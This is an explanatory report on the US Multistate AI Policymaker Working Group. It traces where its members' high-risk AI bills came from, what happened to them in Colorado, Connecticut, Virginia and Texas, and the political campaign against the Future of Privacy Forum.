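# What the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group Achieved

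## How the working group operated and where its bills came from

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was a bipartisan network of US state lawmakers and officials who began meeting in September 2023 to learn about artificial intelligence and coordinate how their states would regulate it. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chaired it, and the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank, convened its meetings until 25 February 2025. By then it had more than 200 members from over 45 states, and its leading members had introduced bills on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. The bills closely resembled one another, in places word for word, and later became a target in the national dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. Determining whether the working group caused the resemblance requires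 knowing who wrote which text and when.

### From privacy law to AI

American states often legislate where Congress does not, and they had done so on data privacy for years. The country has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and its last major federal privacy statute, on children's data online, dates from 1998. State lawmakers expected Congress not to act soon on AI either. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative from Texas, said in October 2023 that he had "zero faith" in federal action before his legislature met in 2025 or 2027, as Pluribus News reported in *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws*. Polonetsky (2025), FPF's chief executive, wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that many of the lawmakers he dealt with would have preferred a federal standard but felt they could not wait for one.

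While helping to write Connecticut's 2022 privacy law, Maroney compared notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator who was then working on Colorado's. He came away thinking that legislators lose a great deal by staying in what he called their own state silo. He told a conference of privacy professionals that he wanted states to share tactics for passing bills as well as expertise (IAPP, 2023). Another motive came from technology companies, which had complained "loud and clear" about a patchwork of state laws, Maroney told Pluribus News (*Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*), and common definitions would ease that complaint while leaving each state free to write its own statute.

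He first described the plan to the same outlet in May 2023. In August, at a national summit of state legislatures in Indianapolis, lawmakers announced a task force to write AI bills with unified language. Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023) named Maroney and Rodriguez among those behind it. More than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states took part in the first meeting on 14 September, according to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* (2023). By October there were more than 90 legislators, and a year later FPF put the number at over 200.

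In an open letter of December 2024, the members wrote that they had been working together since 2022, a year before the first AI meeting. They were most likely counting their cooperation on privacy bills. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* described Maroney as replicating for AI an earlier multistate effort that had harmonised privacy laws. If so, the members' relationships began in 2022, but the working group itself did not start until September 2023.

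### Committee, sessions and drafts

Any state legislator, state-level official or current member of their staff could join. A steering committee chose the topics and the agenda. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) listed eleven committee members that October. Seven were Democratic lawmakers: Maroney, Rodriguez, Katie Fry Hester of Maryland, Steve Elkins and Kristin Bahner of Minnesota, Kristen Gonzalez of New York and Michelle Maldonado of Virginia. Three were Republican lawmakers: Capriglione, Shelley Hughes of Alaska and Fiona McFarland of Florida. The eleventh, Maureen Mahoney, was an official at California's privacy regulator.

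The group alternated between open meetings, where outside experts gave briefings, and closed meetings for lawmakers and their staff. All meetings followed the Chatham House Rule. FPF's question-and-answer page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, explains that this meant participants kept who said what private. Anyone tracing the bills therefore has to rely on their texts, their dates and what members later disclosed.

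FPF provided the administration and helped find speakers. Polonetsky wrote that it did not push lawmakers toward any regulatory approach or draft any bills. He added that more than 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector and that no grant money paid for its work with the group. But FPF's staff were close to the drafting. *U.S. State AI Legislation* (Rice, Francis and Lamont, 2024), an FPF comparison of the 2023 and 2024 bills, reported that FPF had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". The report thanked Maroney for reviewing it, along with two employees of the software company Workday and two of the consumer and civil liberties advocates who thought the bills too weak.

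IAPP published the open letter on 12 December 2024 as *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*. Sixty-two lawmakers from 32 states signed it, including every lawmaker on the steering committee except McFarland. The signatories agreed that AI policy should rest on strong privacy law, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and that humans should be able to oversee systems that make important decisions. In these bills, a consequential decision is one that affects a person's access to, or terms of, things such as work, housing, credit, insurance, education or health care. The signatories promised draft model legislation by early January and added that a model by particular members would not imply endorsement by any other member.

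FPF had published a similar disclaimer and stated that the group did not aim to advance specific policies. But Maroney said in Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate Dems make AI bill a 2025 priority* (2024) that the working group itself would unveil a model bill the next month. The draft formally belonged to Maroney and Rodriguez, but it reached other states under the group's name and through its events.

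The main event was a livestreamed hearing on 27 January 2025. According to FPF's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), fifteen speakers, some chosen by lottery, had five minutes each, followed by up to ten minutes of questions. They addressed the Maroney and Rodriguez framework and Capriglione's Texas bill. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) counted three texts because it treated Connecticut's variation on the framework as a separate one. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Workday had speaking slots, as did the AFL-CIO union federation, Consumer Reports and several campaign groups.

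SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, and EPIC, a privacy campaign group, made conflicting requests. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate on Behalf of the Software & Information Industry*, Abbate (2025) called the framework thoughtful but asked for narrower definitions of its central terms. She also wanted the duty to inform consumers to fall on businesses that use AI systems, not on those that build them. EPIC (2025) urged broad definitions, an outright ban on algorithmic discrimination and a right for individuals to sue. Both worried about loopholes, which were EPIC's main concern. Abbate warned that the Texas exemption for systems under "human oversight" might create unforeseen ones.

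### What a high-risk framework bill required

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and scores the candidates, and a retailer in Denver uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Colorado's SB 205, passed in May 2024, is the fullest example of how a high-risk framework bill would treat them. (The state has since adopted a revised law, signed in May 2026, as S&P Global reported.)

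The software company is a "developer" because it builds the system, and the retailer is a "deployer" because it uses the system on people. Their duties begin if the tool is a high-risk AI system, meaning that it makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. Hiring counts as a consequential decision. The retailer's manager still picks the interviewees, but under Colorado's definition the tool is a substantial factor if its output assists the decision and can alter the outcome. A score that moves an applicant from the top of the pile to the bottom seems to qualify.

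Legislators argued over the words "substantial factor" more than any others. Rice and colleagues set out three thresholds. The lowest covers any tool that "facilitates" a decision, and industry representatives objected that this might cover a spreadsheet. The highest covers only a tool that is the "controlling factor", which civil rights groups thought would encourage companies to have a human rubber-stamp the machine's choice. "Substantial factor" was the compromise, and neither camp liked it. The wording around the phrase mattered too. Maryland's 2025 bill applied to systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a decision or be a substantial factor in one, and Consumer Reports (2025) pointed out that a developer might escape it by labelling a hiring tool for use only with human supervision.

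Once the tool is in scope, the developer must use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This means unlawful differential treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, age, sex or disability, that results from the use of an AI system. Testing the tool for bias does not itself count as discrimination under the definition in Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024). In practice, the developer must give the retailer documentation. According to the law blog Byte Back (2024), this includes a description of the tool's proper and improper uses, a summary of its training data, its limitations, how the developer tested it for discrimination, and whatever the retailer needs for its own assessment. The developer must also post a public statement about its high-risk systems. If it learns that the tool has probably caused discrimination, it has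 ninety days to tell the attorney general and its known customers.

The retailer owes the same reasonable care but has more duties. It must run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment (a written review of the tool's purpose, data, risks and safeguards), describe its high-risk systems on its website, and report any discrimination it discovers to the attorney general within the same ninety-day limit. Some small businesses could skip the programme, the assessment and the website statement.

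An applicant would learn that the tool was in use and what it was for. If rejected, she would get information about the reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data, and an appeal, with a human reviewer where technically feasible. She could not sue under the act, because only the attorney general could enforce it. Either company was presumed to have used reasonable care if it met the act's requirements, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption. Either also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation while following a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. In the ordinary case, the bill required documentation in advance, and litigation was meant to be rare.

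### Tracing the text

The origin of Colorado's bill is the best documented. Byte Back described the sequence the week the bill passed. After the working group had met seven times, Maroney and Rodriguez coordinated their drafting and circulated a first draft to interested parties before either legislature opened its 2024 session. Maroney filed Connecticut's SB 2 in February and revised it several times. Rodriguez filed SB 205 on 10 April, and it largely matched the Connecticut text at that point. IAPP's *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill* reported that Rodriguez told a hearing that month he had been crafting the bill with Maroney. EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) also found that one bill "closely mirrors" the other. Colorado's bill became law, but Connecticut's died in its House under a veto threat.

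Colorado's legislators made changes to Connecticut's bill. Rodriguez's version let the attorney general write rules, which Connecticut's did not, and his colleagues cut a section on general-purpose AI models and dropped criminal justice from the list of consequential decisions. This sequence shows two of the working group's leaders drafting together after its meetings, but it does not show the whole group writing anything. Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024) credited the interstate group with helping to create SB 2 but did not specify who contributed what.

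Many more bills followed in 2025. That January, MultiState's *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025), from a firm that tracks state legislation, counted eleven in seven states and reported that members of the group planned to introduce them in "at least a dozen or two" states. In February the policy writer Dean Ball listed ten states with such bills in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argued that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced one. This is slightly overstated, since the two lists and Colorado's law together cover six of the nine states with a lawmaker on the committee: Colorado, Connecticut, Maryland, New York, Texas and Virginia. MultiState had heard that a Florida bill was coming, and Alaska and Minnesota are on neither list. Ball's list also includes Iowa and Nebraska, where nobody had signed the December letter. Lawmakers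 there may have been members who didn't sign, or they may have copied Colorado's statute.

Hester (2025), a member of the group's committee, told a Maryland Senate committee in her written *Testimony in Support of SB936* that the working group had facilitated discussions of AI consumer protection legislation and that various models were now before the states. She said her own bill "most closely follows" Virginia's, conceded that it had loopholes, and asked her colleagues to consider amendments from advocacy groups. The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination, in Maryland General Assembly's *Senate Bill 936*, is nearly identical to Colorado's. Hester does connect the group to her bill, but she describes the group as a place where legislators compared models and then picked one.

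Ball also compared the exemptions in Virginia's bill with those in the earlier European Union AI Act. The EU law exempts a system from the high-risk category if it is meant to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. Virginia's bill had the same four exemptions in the same order and mostly the same words, which matches too closely to be a coincidence. The European exemption for pattern detection applies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review. The Virginia passage that Ball quoted has no such condition, though Ball did not dwell on the difference. If the Denver retailer's supplier sold to Virginia, it could try to use the fourth exemption by arguing that scoring applicants only prepares for the recruiter's judgment.

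Citing FPF's prominent presence in the European Union, Ball also argued that its role was in many ways to carry European regulation into American statehouses. The shared wording cannot establish that, because legislators who had never met could have taken much of the same vocabulary from common sources. The EU act was public, and state lawmakers told Axios in August 2023 that they meant to build on European work. Rice and colleagues traced the usual definition of AI to the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries. They traced the phrase about "legal or similarly significant effects" to the EU's privacy regulation, though state privacy laws already contained it too. The exception for bias testing matches one in a model bill from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law.

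Workday was another possible source. The company makes human resources software, including hiring tools of the kind in the example. In 2024 The Record obtained a confidential model bill that Workday had been promoting to state lawmakers. Its central passages closely resembled bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Maroney confirmed that Workday had sent him the model and that he had considered its ideas. The passage that alarmed critics limited the rules to tools built or modified to be the "controlling factor" in a decision, which would probably have exempted the Denver retailer. Colorado's law did not adopt that clause and used a "substantial factor" test instead. A Workday executive also presented to the working group on 1 March 2024, but legislators had introduced all six bills by mid-February, so that session cannot explain the resemblance.

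*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, tested the Workday connection on a much larger scale. It compared 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, with three model bills: Workday's, the Lawyers' Committee's, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators. The study's software split the texts into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored each pair by how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more against the bill.

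| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Pham and colleagues found that nine of 1,804 bills matched Workday's model. Their results largely agreed with The Record's, but they added an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835, and found that Connecticut's SB 2 fell below the threshold.

Both findings about Connecticut can be right. The Record read the bill early in the session, when Maroney said he was still refining it, while Pham and colleagues used only the most recent version of each bill. Their ten-sentence rule could also miss a bill that borrowed the definition that determines its whole scope but matched fewer than nine other sentences. The study is good evidence that the later SB 2 was not copied wholesale from Workday's model, but weak evidence about whether Workday influenced the early draft.

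Pham and colleagues were cautious about attributing bills' wording to the Workday text, because three bills from 2023 already matched it and it became public only in March 2024. Workday may have shared the text privately before then, or it may have borrowed from those bills. The earliest use of "controlling factor" that Rice and colleagues found was in a 2023 California bill, which fits either explanation. A larger limitation for assessing the working group is that the Pham study did not use SB 2 or the January 2025 framework as a template, so its counts measure the reach of three other organisations' models and not the group's own.

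Long runs of identical wording show that two texts share a source, but not which text came first or whether the wording was passed on through a closed session, a lobbyist's email or a public website. For Colorado, the dates and the sponsors' statements establish which came first. For Maryland, the evidence is the sponsor's testimony, which points to Virginia as the source.

The testimony suggests that the Texas bill originated outside the group. In a statement of 25 February 2025, FPF denied playing "any role in the Texas AI bill" and said that Capriglione had worked on it with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, after holding his own hearings. His bill also had parts that the Maroney and Rodriguez model lacked, including a third category of company, the "distributor", and a state AI council with power to make rules. But Capriglione sat on the group's steering committee,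 and FPF's denial doesn't cover what he may have picked up from other legislators there. MultiState counted his bill in the new wave, and Abbate told the January hearing that it largely aligned with Colorado's law.

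## What happened to the bills, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in at least a dozen states proposed high-risk framework bills, which would put duties on companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions. Only Colorado enacted one. The table covers the ten states with a member on the working group's steering committee and five others from the list Dean Ball published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025.

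| State | Bill | Sponsor | Furthest stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | SB 24-205 | Rodriguez | Signed, 17 May 2024 | Law, with its start delayed to 30 June 2026 |
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2024) | Maroney | Passed Senate, 24 April 2024 | Died without a House vote, 8 May 2024 |
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2025) | Maroney | Passed Senate, May 2025 | Died without a House vote, 2025 |
| Virginia | HB 2094 | Maldonado | Passed both chambers, February 2025 | Vetoed, March 2025 |
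| Texas | HB 1709, rewritten as HB 149 | Capriglione | Signed, June 2025 | Law in a much narrower form, from 1 January 2026 |
| New York | S 1169 | Gonzalez | Passed one chamber, 2025 | Not enacted in 2025 |
| California | AB 1018 | Bauer-Kahan | Passed one chamber, 2025 | Not enacted in 2025 |
| California | SB 420 | Padilla | Passed one chamber, 2025 | Not enacted in 2025 |
| Maryland | SB 936 | Hester | Passed no chamber | Not enacted in 2025 |
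| Illinois, Nebraska, New Mexico, Oklahoma | SB 2203, LB 642, HB 60, HB 1916 | No committee member | Passed no chamber | Not enacted in 2025 |
| Iowa | No number by February 2025 | No committee member | Passed no chamber | Not enacted in 2025 |
| Alaska, Florida, Minnesota | None on Ball's list | – | – | – |

The entries for bills that passed no chamber are inferred from FPF's count for the year. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found that 19 high-risk bills never got past introduction in 2025 and that five passed at least one chamber, two from California and one each from Connecticut, New York and Virginia. FPF classed the Texas law separately, as a liability measure. So none of Ball's ten states enacted a high-risk framework that year, and six did not get one through any chamber. Maryland's legislature was advancing a bill to study AI instead, and Consumer Federation of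 America's *CFA Leads Coalition Urging Inclusion of Labor, Civil Rights, and Consumer Protection* (2025) complained that industry and business would hold almost all the seats on the study group.

Supporters had hoped for much more. In early January, Bloomberg Government's *States Target AI-Enabled Discrimination in 2025 Legislative Push* (2025) reported that bills in California, Connecticut, New York and Texas would together protect nearly a third of the US population.

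The year before had gone slightly better. The cooperation was at its most public that April, when lawmakers from states including Alaska, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Texas and Virginia argued for their proposals at a joint news conference, described in *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024). A month later, *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI’s hidden role* (Bedayn, 2024) counted seven such bills across the country, of which one had passed. Consumer Reports' *CR AI Policy Tracker* (2024) counted a broader category, bills on automated decisions of any kind, and found 20 introduced and two signed, one in Colorado and one in Illinois that was limited to employment.

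### Connecticut: two Senate votes and no House vote

Connecticut's first AI law came too early for the working group to have shaped it. Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, signed SB 1103 on 7 June 2023, three months before the group first met. The law covers only the state's own use of AI. It required the administrative services department to list, by the end of 2023, every AI system in use at state agencies. *Public Act No. 23-16* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2023) required each entry to record whether the system made or informed decisions and whether anyone had assessed its impact beforehand. From February 2024, agencies could not adopt a system that resulted in unlawful discrimination. In *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*, Mahdavi and Ferguson (2023) noted that legislators had dropped a proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and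 an advisory board. They thought the law still laid the groundwork for a bill on private companies the following year.

Maroney's SB 2 was that bill, and it had bipartisan support in committee. LegiScan's *CT SB00002* (2024) shows that one committee approved it 22-0 in March 2024 and another 29-6 in April. The Senate then passed it 24-12 on party lines. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024), Microsoft and IBM favoured the bill, Google had moved from opposed to neutral, and the Consumer Technology Association was against it.

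The House never voted. Speaker Matt Ritter, also a Democrat, had warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call the bill unless it met Governor Lamont's concerns, and Maroney's cuts did not go far enough. Lamont thought the bill was premature and feared it would drive away technology companies. CBIA's *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* reported that Lamont also said Connecticut would do better to work with a consortium of other states. Maroney was already chairing a similar group, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, but Lamont may have meant states that would legislate together, which a discussion group could not promise. Even so, Colorado's House passed its version of Maroney's bill on 8 May, the day Connecticut's session ended.

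In 2025 Maroney made major concessions to win Republican votes. Hours before the Senate debate, he removed the provisions on algorithmic discrimination. Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill* reported that he had said earlier that day he would only change them from a mandate to an incentive. The revised bill also exempted health care. CT Mirror (2025) reported that it passed 32-4, with seven of the eleven Republicans in favour. Gary Winfield, a Democratic senator who voted for it, said the deletion left "a glaring hole".

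Lamont threatened a veto again, and Ritter again declined to call the bill. The governor's innovation chief, Dan O'Keefe, argued that a state with one percent of the country's population should not be among the first to pass such a law. The bill had by then lost its central duty, so Lamont cannot have objected only to that duty. He told reporters he worried about "a patchwork quilt of regulations" across the states, with Connecticut's stricter than most. The working group existed partly to prevent such a patchwork, but it could not assure a governor that other states would follow. Maroney and Lamont did not reach a deal until 2026, as International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* reported.

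Some of what Maroney wanted became law in 2025 by another route, his SB 1295, which amended the state's privacy law. It lets consumers opt out of automated systems that use their personal data for significant decisions, such as those on housing, insurance or employment. They can also question a decision and, if it concerns housing, correct the data behind it, according to CT Mirror (2025). Gluck and colleagues add that companies must assess the impact of such systems. In their open letter, the members had called strong privacy law the proper basis for AI policy, and Connecticut's private-sector rules passed only as changes to its privacy law.

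### Virginia: a veto on grounds of cost

Virginia was the only state besides Colorado where a high-risk framework bill reached a governor's desk intact. Michelle Maldonado's HB 2094 passed both chambers in February 2025. IAPP judged it similar to Colorado's law but with fewer requirements. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March, calling it a "rigid framework" that would fall hardest on smaller firms and startups without large legal departments. His remarks are quoted in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025), published by Engine, an advocacy group for startups.

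Most of the work the bill required was writing documents such as impact assessments. A large bank already has people who do this, but a thirty-person firm probably doesn't, so Youngkin's point about who would feel the burden is plausible.

The size of the burden is much less certain. Ball cited an estimate from the Center for European Policy Studies that the European Union's AI Act could add up to 17 percent to a company's spending on AI, with 5 to 15 percent more typical. That estimate predates ChatGPT and concerns a different statute. Nobody could measure the cost of a Colorado-type law directly, because none was in force. Gluck and colleagues report that civil society groups answered the wider criticism by arguing that HB 2094 and Colorado's law were far narrower than the European act, and that shared definitions made the state measures look more like it than they were. This is a reasonable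 reply to the charge of importing European law, but it does not answer Youngkin's complaint about small firms.

In May, Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, told a Senate committee in Denver that Colorado was still alone. She said other states had tried to follow, but their bills had stalled or been vetoed.

### Colorado: a law that kept waiting to start

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024 and wrote to legislators the same day about his doubts. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that he feared a state-by-state patchwork would hold back innovation and competition. He was willing to sign because the law would not start until 1 February 2026, which left time to change it. Many of its supporters also expected changes. The delay also gave opponents nearly two years to fight the law before any company had to comply.

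A 26-member task force took up the revisions in August 2024. Rodriguez chaired it, and the other members included legislators, company representatives, a union lobbyist, consumer advocates and FPF's Tatiana Rice. After six meetings it sorted the disputed points by how close its members were to agreement. Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found consensus on a handful of minor changes and thought more talks could settle which decisions count as consequential. On other points the two sides firmly disagreed, and the task force made no substantive recommendation. These included:

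- the meaning of "substantial factor", which determines which systems the law covers;
- the duty of care, including whether to have one at all;
- the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees;
- the consumer's right to appeal;
- whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acts.

These are the law's main provisions. After five months of meetings, participants still disagreed about whether to amend them, as well as how.

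Rodriguez introduced a revision, SB 25-318, on 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended. It would have postponed much of the law to 2027 and raised the small-business threshold to 100 workers. Companies said they had no time to study it. The head of the state bankers' association objected that one passage would bring every approved or declined card transaction under the law and require banks to notify customers whenever they blocked one for suspected fraud. A lobbyist for the AFL-CIO union federation complained that industry had received 90 percent of what it wanted and still refused. On 5 May Rodriguez asked the committee to shelve his bill, and it voted 5-2 to do so, as The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Polis, the attorney general and four other prominent Democrats wrote that day to ask for a delay until January 2027, but it was too late for the legislature to act.

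Polis got a shorter delay in a special session that August. The sponsors first announced a deal that combined new consumer protections with lighter regulation, but business and technology leaders defeated it within days, according to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Legislators then cut the bill to a single change, a new start date of 30 June 2026. The House passed it 48-14 on 26 August after briefly voting for an October start date, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado’s AI Act* (2025), and Polis signed it two days later.

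Brianna Titone withdrew as a sponsor of the bill and urged colleagues to reject it. She told The Colorado Sun (2025) that big technology companies "do not want any liability". In Kiowa County Press, William Lindstedt, a Democrat who had sponsored a more moderate bill, welcomed the extra time. Both accounts fit what happened, because the task force had identified real drafting problems and each postponement left the companies that opposed the law with no duties under it. In May 2026, before the new date arrived, Polis signed a replacement (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

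### Texas: from duties to prohibitions

Giovanni Capriglione's first bill, HB 1709, followed Colorado's model but went further than it by letting individuals sue. In March 2025 he introduced a heavily altered version, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott, a fellow Republican, signed in June. Both versions were called the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act.

| | HB 1709 as filed | HB 149 as signed |
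|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination |
| Impact assessments and risk programmes | Mandatory for deployers | Voluntary, but useful as a defence |
| Companies covered | Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of AI systems generally |
| Who may sue | Attorney general and individuals | Attorney general only |

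The most important change was to the rule on discrimination. Under Colorado's law, a company can be liable for a tool that puts older applicants at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Under HB 149, the state must show that the company meant to discriminate, and an unequal effect is not enough by itself to prove that. If the retailer that scores job applicants moved from Denver to Dallas, and its tool had learned from old hiring records to mark down women, the retailer would probably not be breaking the Texas act, though federal employment law would still apply. Unintended bias was the main harm the high-risk framework bills were written to prevent.

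HB 149 also bans systems that incite self-harm or crime or that generate sexual deepfakes of minors, and it bars governments from using AI for social scoring. None of these prohibitions requires an ordinary employer to do anything before using a hiring tool.

The governance duties partly survived. If the attorney general opens an inquiry, a company must produce records of the system's data inputs, outputs, evaluations, monitoring and safeguards. It has 60 days to cure a violation. It also escapes prosecution if it finds a violation through its own review and can show a risk management programme that substantially follows a recognised standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. Colorado's law had a similar defence. IAPP concludes that the law presupposes robust internal governance without directly requiring it. The rewrite kept the defence for companies in recognisable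 form, but not the duties it originally accompanied.

### The wider output of state AI laws

High-risk bills were a small part of what states did about AI. In their open letter of December 2024, the members counted 31 states that had enacted AI laws or resolutions that year, up from 18 in 2023. They also listed new advisory councils and task forces in ten states and Puerto Rico, grant programmes in five states and deepfake laws in at least 27. The members didn't claim all of this as the group's achievement, though a quick reader might think they did, because the list comes right after a sentence about their work together since 2022.

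The letter's lists give a rough idea of the group's effect on deepfake laws. The letter lists 30 states that passed one in 2024. They include about two-thirds of the 32 states with a legislator among the signatories and half of the 18 without. The difference is modest, and states with busier legislatures would tend to have both more signatories and more laws. Signing is also an imperfect measure of membership, because the group had members in over 45 states. Deepfake laws would very likely have spread without the group.

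The group has a better claim to credit for some rules on government use of AI. According to the letter, Colorado, Maryland and New York began requiring state bodies in 2024 to assess the impact of their AI systems, and each of the three had a lawmaker on the steering committee. But Connecticut had adopted the same idea before the group existed, so legislators could have taken it from that statute without the group's help.

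For 2025, FPF tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private companies, out of more than 1,000 that mentioned AI. It counted about 9 percent as "enacted", meaning that they had passed both chambers. The count, published in October, listed eleven signed laws with direct duties or consequences for industry and nine more bills awaiting a decision. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already signed one of the nine, a bill on frontier models, on 29 September. On 13 October he signed another, on companion chatbots, and vetoed a third, written by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a signatory of the letter.

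Signatories of the letter sponsored four of the eleven signed laws: Maroney's privacy amendments, Capriglione's act, a Maine law on chatbot disclosure and Montana's SB 212. That is a large share for 62 people in a country with more than 7,000 state legislators. The most likely reason is that the legislators who join a group about AI bills are the ones who write them. The four laws also have different aims. Montana's protects a "right to compute" and requires the state to show a compelling interest before it restricts the use of AI.

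Yet Montana's law also requires a risk policy for AI that is a substantial factor in consequential decisions at critical infrastructure sites, language also used in the high-risk framework bills. Gluck and colleagues find Colorado's definitions in that law, in a Utah law on high-risk consumer interactions, and in laws on government use of AI in Arkansas, Kentucky and Texas. Other states covered similar ground by amending older laws or writing regulations, as California and New Jersey did for automated decisions, though Gluck and colleagues note that many of these efforts predate Colorado's law. Rice, one of the three authors, had helped run the working group for FPF and so had a stake in its legacy, but anyone can compare the terms in the statutes. Several of these states are Republican-led, and their legislators used Colorado's terms but left out most of the duties those terms were written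 for.

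## The campaign against the group and the fight over federal preemption

In January 2025, as sponsors filed a new round of bills, conservative and free-market commentators began a campaign against FPF, the think tank that convened the working group. FPF withdrew about a month later. In May, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had a leading part in both, but his involvement does not by itself show that the group's bills caused the attempt to override state law.

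### Grants, Europe and hidden coordination

In late January, the British opinion site UnHerd attacked Capriglione's Texas bill as one of more than ten almost identical bills by members of FPF's group. It claimed that the bills' rules against disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, would bring diversity policies into AI through the states just as President Trump was removing them from the federal government.

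On 24 January Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, challenged Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, an extract from a news report. In February Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, wrote in Fox News (2025) that nonprofits like FPF were "busy drafting state bills" to preserve President Biden's agenda. He also argued that heavy compliance work would protect large companies from small rivals. His evidence that FPF wrote the bills was that they were alike and their sponsors had connections to FPF, but neither fact shows who wrote them.

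Cruz turned the complaint into an official inquiry. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published a letter of 7 April in which Cruz, its chairman, asked how much federal grants had influenced FPF's advocacy in the states. He demanded the names of staff who had worked with the group, a list of every AI meeting since January 2024 with its participants, and a list of every web page FPF had changed since the 2024 election. He gave FPF two weeks to answer.

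The accusers counted the grants differently. UnHerd's figures add up to $1.7 million: the State Department gave $1 million, the National Science Foundation half a million, and the Department of Energy the remaining $200,000. Lonsdale wrote that federal agencies had obligated, or committed to pay, nearly $5 million to FPF over fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Fiscal year 2023 ended about two weeks after the working group's first meeting. Cruz gave no total but asked about two awards from February 2024, one from the National Science Foundation and one from the Department of Energy.

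None of the three traced a payment to the working group. The Future of Privacy Forum replied on 25 February that the grants paid for training on cross-border data flows and for work on technologies that protect privacy, and that it had never sought grant money for its state work. The two awards Cruz named came five months after the group first met, so they cannot be the reason it began. A grant for one project can free up money for another, but that is a much weaker charge than Lonsdale's.

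Cruz's criticism of FPF's website was better supported. FPF had announced the two awards in a press release, saying in the title that they would advance the White House executive order on AI. After Trump revoked that order, FPF changed the title and removed the references to equity. Its reply didn't mention the edits. FPF may have wanted to protect its grants, since Trump had told agencies to end "equity-related" ones. The edits were embarrassing for an organisation that promised transparency, but they aren't evidence of who wrote the state bills.

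FPF denied importing European-style regulation and said it agreed with Vice President JD Vance that the European model would not work in the United States. Virginia's bill shared wording with the EU's AI Act, but that does not show that FPF supplied it.

The charge of hidden coordination was partly right. FPF had publicised the group and livestreamed its hearing, but it named only the steering committee, and Cruz objected to that secrecy. He was less careful about who wrote the bills. A footnote in his letter listed the Virginia, Texas and Colorado measures as "state AI laws developed with FPF's assistance", although only Colorado's was law at the time. The Senate Commerce Committee's accompanying press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF "a key player" in creating the Texas bill. FPF had denied any role in that bill six weeks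 earlier, and Cruz offered no evidence to the contrary.

By then FPF had already left, announcing its withdrawal in the same reply of 25 February. It said it did not want "misperceptions" about the working group to damage its wider reputation for being non-partisan. Cruz's letter therefore cannot have caused the withdrawal, but the earlier attacks very probably did. Cruz suspected that Trump's orders on grants had played a part, and FPF's concern for its reputation doesn't rule that out.

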